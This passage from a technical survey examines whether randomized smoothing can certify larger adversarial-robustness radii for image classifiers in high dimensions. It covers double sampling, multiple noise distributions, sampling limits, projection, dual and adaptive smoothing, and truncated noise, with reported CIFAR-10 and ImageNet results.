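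Their measurements use 100,000 noisy copies per image, half from each distribution. The table gives certified accuracy for networks trained with noise alone and for networks trained with consistency training, which rewards a network for giving similar outputs on different noisy copies of an image. Each entry shows the accuracy from p_A alone, then the accuracy with double sampling.

| Data set | Training | L2 radius 1 | L2 radius 2 | L2 radius 3 |
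|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 18.9% → 20.6% | 4.1% → 6.4% | 0.1% → 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | 32.3% → 35.2% | 13.8% → 15.3% | 5.1% → 6.5% |
| ImageNet | Noise | 33.2% → 35.3% | 13.7% → 18.7% | 3.6% → 5.7% |
| ImageNet | Consistency | 36.8% → 39.3% | 19.1% → 22.6% | 8.5% → 10.4% |

For the networks trained with noise, at equal accuracy, interpolation gives a radius 5 to 9% larger on CIFAR-10 and 9 to 19% larger on ImageNet. The greater gain on ImageNet agrees with the theory, but the radius would have to grow by a factor of seven to offset the loss in L-infinity from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. Li and colleagues report that ordinary Gaussian smoothing with the strongest training methods matches or slightly beats their results, and suggest that training designed for double sampling could change this.

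### Many noise distributions

Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, separate the noise used to smooth the classifier from the noise used to gather information about it. The smoothing noise stays the same, so the predictions do not change. Only the certification uses other distributions, and adding one can shrink but never enlarge the set of base classifiers that fit the measurements.

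They study uniform noise in an L2 ball and a boundary shaped like a cone with its tip at the input. In the extreme case, the cone is so thin that the base classifier is right almost everywhere. The true vote then stays at 1 under any attack, but a certificate from a single distribution must allow for the wrong class everywhere outside the ball, so the vote it guarantees goes to 0 as d grows. This result assumes a fixed ball radius, so the noise per pixel shrinks as 1/√d, as in the setting Wu and colleagues plot. If the noise per pixel is fixed, the gap between the true and the guaranteed vote hardly depends on the dimension, and is about 0.38 for an attack of length σ.

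Ettedgui and colleagues tested how often real networks leave such a gap by measuring the vote on CIFAR-10 images under uniform noise, then again with the noise radius increased by 0.05. A half-space classifier's vote for the top class would fall, but the measured vote rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, so a single-distribution certificate is not optimal for those images. The test does not measure how much certified radius is lost, and if the two votes were almost equal, sampling error alone would make the vote appear to rise for about half of the images.

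Their main theorem is that, with enough noise distributions, the certificate can get arbitrarily close to the true worst-case vote. The proof divides the space around the input into a grid of small cubes and uses uniform noise on each cube to check whether the base classifier returns the top class throughout. Unlike the Taylor series, this reconstructs the base classifier itself, so it works for any smoothing noise. The number of cubes is exponential in d, and even a grid with two cells per coordinate has about 10⁹²⁵ cubes on CIFAR-10.

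Knowing the shape of the boundary can greatly reduce this number. If we know that the boundary is a cone with its tip at the input, two uniform distributions of different radius are enough to find its angle and compute the exact certificate. Ettedgui and colleagues hope for something similar with ReLU networks, whose boundaries consist of flat pieces, but they did not implement a certificate. Finding the worst classifier under many constraints is a hard optimization problem, although they show that Gaussian measurements reduce the required integrals to two dimensions.

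### What a finite number of copies can show

All these methods learn about the base classifier by running it on noisy copies of the input, which limits the radius they can certify however they use the results. Take a base classifier that returns the top class everywhere except beyond a flat boundary at distance t from the input. The smoothed classifier's true L2 radius is exactly t. With Gaussian noise, a copy lands beyond the boundary with probability Φ(−t/σ). If t is slightly more than 3.81σ, the chance that none of 100,000 copies does so is above 0.001, the usual failure rate. A method that certified a radius larger than t after seeing no errors would therefore be wrong about this classifier too often. The cap of 3.81σ thus applies to certificates that use gradients or mirrored copies as well as to the formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

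The noise that Li and colleagues use on ImageNet sometimes produces much longer vectors, which raises the cap for 100,000 copies to about 4.75σ. Their theorem guarantees a radius of at least 0.02σ√d = 7.8σ on ImageNet, but certifying that radius would take at least 140 million copies, even for a network that never made a mistake.

The boundary can face any corner of the L-infinity cube. To certify a fixed L-infinity radius ε with Gaussian noise, the number of copies therefore has to grow roughly as

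e^(dε²/(2σ²))

For 8/255 on ImageNet with σ = 1, this means about 3 × 10³⁴ copies. Choosing the copies carefully instead of drawing them at random would not help much. The cube has 2^d corners, and a copy at distance σ√d from the input lies beyond the boundary for at most a fraction e^(−t²/(2σ²)) of the corners. Copies much further away than the smoothing noise reaches provide no information, because the boundary need not extend that far.

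The theorems of Mohapatra, Li, Ettedgui and their colleagues correctly show that the 2020 limits depend on using p_A alone. But if a method uses more information and can get it only by running the network, the number of noisy copies of the input it needs grows with the dimension. To avoid this, a certificate needs knowledge that does not come from sampling, such as the network's weights or a guarantee about the shape of its boundary.

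### More than two classes

Yang and colleagues proved their theorem for two classes and noted that certificates might also get around it when there are more, because it was unclear whether an equally strong limit holds in that case. They added that existing certificates could not benefit, because these certificates consider only the two most likely classes and bound separately how far each one's vote can change.

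Using the probabilities of other classes can enlarge the certified radius by a constant factor. Suppose an ImageNet network returns the top class on 90% of noisy copies of an image, and the other 10% are spread evenly over the other 999 classes. The runner-up then has p_B = 0.0001, and the formula with both probabilities gives a radius of 2.5σ, almost double the 1.28σ from p_A alone. Real networks rarely spread their votes this evenly, since most of the remaining votes tend to go to a single class.

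For Gaussian noise, knowing the probabilities of the other classes does not help a certificate escape the limit. Kumar and colleagues derived their limit for i.i.d. noise using a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the coordinates. Such a classifier can match any list of class probabilities, and for Gaussian noise it is always the worst case. Their limit therefore holds for any number of classes.

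When the noise can vary arbitrarily with the input, more information about the classifier could improve the certificate only where the votes are scattered over many classes. A certificate that has to hold for every base classifier must also hold for those that return only two of the classes, and the two-class theorem applies to them.

When a certificate uses gradients or a second distribution, classes beyond the top two can affect it, and accounting for them takes more computation. Levine and colleagues point out that comparing the top class with the runner-up is not enough, because a less likely class with a larger gradient might overtake the top class first. The certificate would need a gradient estimate for every class, and even then it might not be tight. The version of double sampling for C classes that Li and colleagues prove tight needs C − 1 extra distributions, or 999 on ImageNet.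 *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) still reduces the problem to two classes, scoring a noisy copy +1 for the top class, −1 for the runner-up and 0 for anything else.

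## Can smoothing in fewer dimensions give larger radii?

Smoothing in fewer dimensions enlarges the L-infinity radius only if the reduction removes most of the length of an L-infinity attack. Reductions that keep photographs recognizable mostly preserve that length. Blum and colleagues suggested smoothing a version of the image compressed by principal component analysis (PCA) or an autoencoder to get around their own lower bound. PCA keeps the directions in which a data set varies most and drops the rest. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to turn an image into a short code and back.

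### From the code back to the image

Suppose an encoder turns an image into a code of k numbers, and we add Gaussian noise to the code. The usual certificate then guarantees that the label stays the same as long as the code moves by less than R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). But the attacker changes the image, so we must also prove that no allowed change to the image moves the code by R or more. Khilji and colleagues likewise require a verified bound on how far a learned map can move the centre of the noise. Such a bound is hard to get for an ordinary autoencoder, because a small change to a neural network's input can have a large effect inside the network. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, by Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, describes one exception, an encoder by Zeng and colleagues (2021) made of orthogonal layers, which never increase distances. The L2 radius of the code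 is then a valid L2 radius for the image. This radius is no larger, though, and the main benefit is speed.

The linear case can be worked out completely. Let the code be the components of the image along k directions at right angles to each other, as in PCA. The code never moves further than the image does, and it moves exactly as far when the attack lies within the k directions, so the L2 radius is R, as before. For L-infinity, the largest movement of the code is εN, where N is the length of the longest projection of any vector with entries ±1. The certified L-infinity radius is therefore

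R_∞ = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) / N

Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) show in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* that N lies between √k and √d. The upper end is the length of a vector of ±1 entries. The lower end holds because the squared length of the projection averages k over all such vectors. Computing N exactly is intractable in general, so they compute an upper bound that is at most about 25% above N.

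At best, smoothing in k dimensions replaces √d with √k, but PCA on photographs falls far short of this. N equals the largest L1 norm of any unit vector in the subspace, which is close to √d if the subspace contains a direction spread evenly over all the pixels. The strongest principal component of most photo collections is close to such a direction, overall brightness. An attacker who brightens every pixel by ε therefore moves the code by almost ε√d, however few components one keeps. Even a random unit vector has an L1 norm of about 0.8√d.

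A subspace that keeps k pixel values and ignores the others does reach √k. Keeping one pixel from each 2 × 2 block of an ImageNet image halves the divisor from 388 to 194, which doubles the L-infinity radius at a given σ and p_A. But if the four pixels in a block are nearly alike, ordinary smoothing can reach the same radius with noise of 2σ, by Cohen and colleagues' averaging argument. Dropping pixels that the task needs lowers p_A.

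Yang and colleagues' theorem also applies to encoders, because it covers any rule that assigns a distribution to each input. A projection can avoid the theorem only by violating its accuracy condition, which means mapping some distant inputs to the same code.

### The same idea in another basis

Awasthi and colleagues get a smaller N by changing the threat model. They measure perturbations in the coordinates of the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes an image by the strengths of a set of wave patterns. In these coordinates, a subspace of slowly varying patterns is close to one spanned by k coordinates, so N can be near √k. They kept 200 of 1,024 dimensions in each of CIFAR-10's three colour channels (k = 600) and proved N ≤ 30.2, compared with √d = 55.4 and a best possible value of √600 = 24.5. At the same L2 radius, this makes the L-infinity radius 1.8 times as large as it would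 be with N = √d.

That radius limits how much the attacker may change each wave strength. It guarantees little against pixel changes, because brightening one channel by ε everywhere changes a single wave strength by 32ε. Awasthi and colleagues argue that robustness in the DCT basis matters in its own right, since a large change to a few wave strengths is visible even when every pixel changes by at most 0.09. This is a reasonable goal, but it does not solve the pixel problem.

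Awasthi and colleagues also used projection to improve L2 certificates. If images lie close to a subspace with r of n dimensions, noise confined to it can in theory be √(n/r) times stronger without obscuring the image, or 2.26 times for their projection. In practice, half of that worked best, which is only 13% more noise than without the projection. Among networks with 35% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1, ordinary accuracy was about 65% with the projection and 50% without it. They prove that smoothing inside the subspace is equivalent to ordinary smoothing of a network whose first layer is the projection. The gain therefore comes from a higher p_A, not a new formula, because the projection removes noise before it reaches the rest of the network.

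### A cylinder instead of a ball

Pfrommer and colleagues project the image onto its first k principal components, add noise there, rebuild the image and classify it. The certificate covers every attack whose projection onto these components is shorter than R. These attacks form a cylinder, which is a ball of radius R in the k directions that the projection keeps and is unbounded in the other d − k.

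To compare this region with a ball, they measure its volume inside the cube of valid images. The volume is at least

π^(k/2)/Γ(k/2 + 1) · r^k · (1 − 2r − 2t)^(d−k)

for any r up to R with r + t at most 1/2, where Γ is the gamma function and t measures how close the image can come to uniform mid-grey when one adds only removed patterns. The factor that shrinks faster than exponentially now depends on k. The bound is largest at a radius of at most k/(2d), or 0.073 on CIFAR-10 with k = 450, so it ignores much of the certified region.

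The reported improvements in volume are enormous. The table gives the median volume of the certified region as a power of ten, along with ordinary accuracy. SVHN is a set of small photographs of house numbers, and its images have the same dimension as those in CIFAR-10.

| Data set | k | Accuracy, ordinary smoothing | Accuracy, projected | Volume, ordinary | Volume, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
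| CIFAR-10 | 450 | 87.8% | 85.8% | 10^(−4377) | 10^(−3175) |
| SVHN | 150 | 92.6% | 91.4% | 10^(−4280) | 10^(−1578) |

In 3,072 dimensions, the factor of 10^1202 in volume on CIFAR-10 is equivalent to making the radius of an L2 ball 2.5 times larger. On SVHN, the equivalent is 7.6 times. These figures are averages over directions, but an attacker can choose the direction where the certificate is weakest. The balls in the projected space had radii similar to those of ordinary smoothing, so the shortest attack that escapes the certificate is about the same length as before. For L-infinity, a uniform change in brightness is enough to keep the certified radius near R/√d.

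Their attack experiment supports the same conclusion. They attacked an unprotected network using only the patterns that carry the last 1% of the variance in CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded, so the weakness that projection removes is real. An unrestricted attack was equally successful with about a quarter of the L-infinity budget, which suggests that an attacker limited by L-infinity depends mostly on the directions that the projection keeps.

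The method was not tested on ImageNet. Checking whether one particular attack lies in the certified region is easy at any image size, but computing t for the volume bound takes 16 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and would have needed more memory than was available for ImageNet.

### Two half-images

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, by Xia, Yu and colleagues, divides all of an image's pixels between two classifiers. In each 2 × 2 block, one classifier gets the two pixels on one diagonal and the other gets the remaining two. Each half has its own noise with standard deviation σ, and the method returns the class with the highest sum of the two classifiers' probabilities. The 2025 *Dual Randomized Smoothing* is a different method.

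The guarantee has a short proof. Let p₁ and p₂ be the top class's probabilities on the two halves, and let the attack have L2 length r₁ on one and r₂ on the other. By the usual Gaussian argument, the sum after the attack is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r₁/σ) + Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) − r₂/σ)

The top class is safe while this exceeds 1, half of the total of 2. Since Φ(u) + Φ(v) > 1 exactly when u + v > 0, the label cannot change as long as r₁ + r₂ < σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The shortest attack that violates this condition is split equally between the halves, so the certified L2 radius is

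R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂))

With p₁ = p₂ = p_A, the radius is √2·σΦ⁻¹(p_A), 41% larger than with ordinary smoothing at the same σ. An L-infinity attack that changes every pixel by ε is also split equally between the two parts, so the L-infinity radius is still R/√d. For ImageNet at σ = 0.5, it is at most 1.8/255, even with unanimous votes.

Xia and colleagues present the method as a remedy for the curse of dimensionality because the upper bound they derive from Wu and colleagues' ball bound falls as 1/√m + 1/√n, where m and n are the sizes of the two parts. With equal parts, this sum is 2√2/√d, so the bound still falls as 1/√d. At a fixed σ, the bound is about 7.1σ for any split and any dimension, while the bound for ordinary smoothing stays at about 5σ. The ratio is again √2. Raising the upper bound does not by itself certify a larger radius, and at a given σ and p_A the method increases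 the certified radius only by that factor.

Ordinary smoothing gets the same factor by raising σ by 41%, if p_A does not drop. It should stay roughly the same, because a network that sees the whole image can average the two diagonals of each block. The fair comparison is therefore between dual smoothing at σ = 0.18 and ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.25, or between dual smoothing at 0.36 and ordinary smoothing at 0.50. The table gives the average certified L2 radius that Xia and colleagues measured.

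| Data set | Training | Ordinary, 0.25 | Dual, 0.18 | Dual, 0.25 | Ordinary, 0.50 | Dual, 0.36 | Dual, 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet | Noise | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet | Consistency | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

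At equal σ, dual smoothing raises the average radius by 6 to 30%. In the fair comparison, the gain is 16% in one case and at most 7% in the other seven. Ordinary accuracy also rises, by 0.5 to 7 points. Some of the improvement probably comes from adding up the votes of two networks. When Xia and colleagues used two networks instead of one for dual smoothing at σ = 0.18, the average radius grew by another 4 to 6%, about the size of the typical gain in the table. They did not give ordinary smoothing a second network. Dual smoothing also takes twice the computation of ordinary smoothing, because it runs a network on 100,000 noisy copies of each half.

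At an L2 radius of 2 on ImageNet, dual smoothing does only slightly better than ordinary smoothing. It certifies 21% of images, and Cohen and colleagues had already certified 19% using ordinary smoothing with σ = 1. The dual smoothing comparison shows ordinary smoothing certifying none because it stops at σ = 0.5, where the number of samples limits ordinary smoothing to radii below 2.

The largest reported gains, such as 10 points of certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, come from a version that first denoises the image with a diffusion model. This version recombines the two noisy halves before denoising, on the grounds that an attack on the classifier has only a minor influence on the denoiser. But the proof requires each vote to depend on only one half. If both votes depend on the whole noisy image, each has to withstand the whole attack, and the provable radius is smaller by a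 factor of √2.

Splitting into more parts does not change this conclusion. With three parts of equal confidence, the attacker can spread the attack evenly or concentrate it on two of them. When the votes are nearly unanimous, attacking two parts takes a shorter perturbation, about 6.3σ instead of 6.6σ at p_A = 0.99993. Xia and colleagues found that the search for the worst case is no longer convex with more than two parts, and they gave no certificate for that case. Even with a certificate, each part would contain fewer pixels and p_A would drop, as it does when ordinary smoothing uses more noise.

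### A second look at the image

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) makes several copies of the image in turn, each with fresh noise, and uses the earlier copies to choose what the next one shows. Noise that depends on the input usually weakens a certificate. This method avoids the problem because it chooses what the second copy shows using only the first noisy copy, so the same first copy leads to the same choice whether or not the image was attacked.

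The proof borrows from differential privacy. For an attack of L2 length r, a look with noise σ₁ makes the original and attacked images as hard to tell apart as two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means r/σ₁ apart. If the later looks have noise σ₂, σ₃ and so on, then all of them together are no more revealing than one pair of normal distributions with means

r · √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …)

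apart, even though each look was designed after the previous one. The certified L2 radius is therefore σΦ⁻¹(p_A), where 1/σ² is the sum of the terms under the root. This is exactly the radius of one ordinary look with noise σ, so adapting costs nothing.

Adapting can also help for L-infinity. Suppose the first look yields a mask w, with a value between 0 and 1 for each coordinate, and the second look shows the masked image. An L-infinity attack of size ε moves the masked image by at most ε‖w‖₂ in L2 norm, instead of ε√d. The second look can then use noise of only σ₂‖w‖₂/√d and give the same protection as noise of σ₂ on the whole image. The L-infinity radius is still σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d, as for a single look, but the second look shows the relevant part of the image with less noise.

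A simple case shows how much clearer the object becomes. Suppose both looks have noise √2σ before masking, and the mask keeps a share q of the pixels and blacks out the rest. Combining the two looks leaves noise of σ√(2q/(1 + q)) on the pixels that the mask keeps. If the mask keeps everything, this equals σ, the same as under ordinary smoothing. If the object fills a quarter of the image, it is 0.63σ, so one could raise σ by a factor of 1.6 before the object became as noisy as under ordinary smoothing with the original σ. The surroundings are visible only in the first look, with noise of 1.41σ. The protection is specific to L-infinity, because an attacker with an L2 budget could use all of it on a few of the pixels that the mask keeps, where the noise is now weaker.

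A factor of 1.6 is useful, but it does not grow with the dimension if the object fills the same share of the image. The gain from masking does grow if the object keeps a fixed number of pixels while the image around it grows. But σ must rise as √d to hold the L-infinity radius constant, so the object's signal-to-noise ratio in the first look shrinks as 1/√d, and beyond some image size no network can locate the object. Unlike PCA, this method adapts the reduction to each image, but it still has to find the relevant pixels under full-strength noise.

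### Using the range of valid pixel values

Gaussian noise pushes many pixel values outside the valid range. A certificate could take that range into account by keeping only noisy copies that fall inside it, or by considering only attacks that produce valid images.

Discarding noisy copies can invalidate a certificate, but Khilji and colleagues prove that the certificate remains valid when the set of allowed copies is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The cube of valid images is convex, so one can compute p_A among valid copies only and use σΦ⁻¹(p_A) as the radius. Valid copies can be sampled by drawing each coordinate separately from a Gaussian truncated to [0, 1]. This gives the same distribution as drawing Gaussian copies and discarding the invalid ones, which would be impractical because, for a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.25,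 only about one copy in 10⁶² is valid.

The theorem leaves little room for a gain, however. It holds because cutting off the noise makes any two centres at least as hard to tell apart as before, whether they are an image and its attacked copy or images of a cat and a dog. At a black pixel with σ = 0.25, the cut-off noise has only 36% of the original variance, but moving the centre by a small ε also moves the average of the noisy values by only 0.36ε. In high dimension, the cut-off noise therefore behaves for small changes like Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.66σ. Both the true radius and the difficulty of recognition rise accordingly, so the trade-off between them is the same as with Gaussian noise.

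Filters with other shapes have lowered certified accuracy so far. Khilji and colleagues tested one that keeps a copy only if its component along a learned direction falls within either of two narrow bands. They certified it with a separate argument based on the variance of the remaining copies. On 2,000 test images at σ = 0.25, their best certificate covered 892 at an L2 radius of 0.2 and 381 at 0.5, compared with 948 and 529 for smoothing without the filter. For a released filter that discards copies on which the network is unsure, a valid certificate covered 32% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, compared with 39% without the filter. When they tuned its threshold on separate data, the best setting discarded nothing.

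Limiting the attacker to valid images does not help either, at least for certificates computed from p_A alone. Every pixel value is at least 0.5 away from one end of its range, so an attacker can move all of them by any ε up to 0.5 and still have a valid image. This attack has L2 length ε√d. The base classifier could still be a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to the attack, in which case the smoothed classifier changes its prediction at a valid image. The same direction works for L2 attacks of any length up to √d/2, which is 27.7 on CIFAR-10. Khilji and colleagues cite two methods that use the bounded range, by Kou and colleagues (2022) and by Voracek and Hein (2023). The second is for L1, where dimension was not the obstacle.
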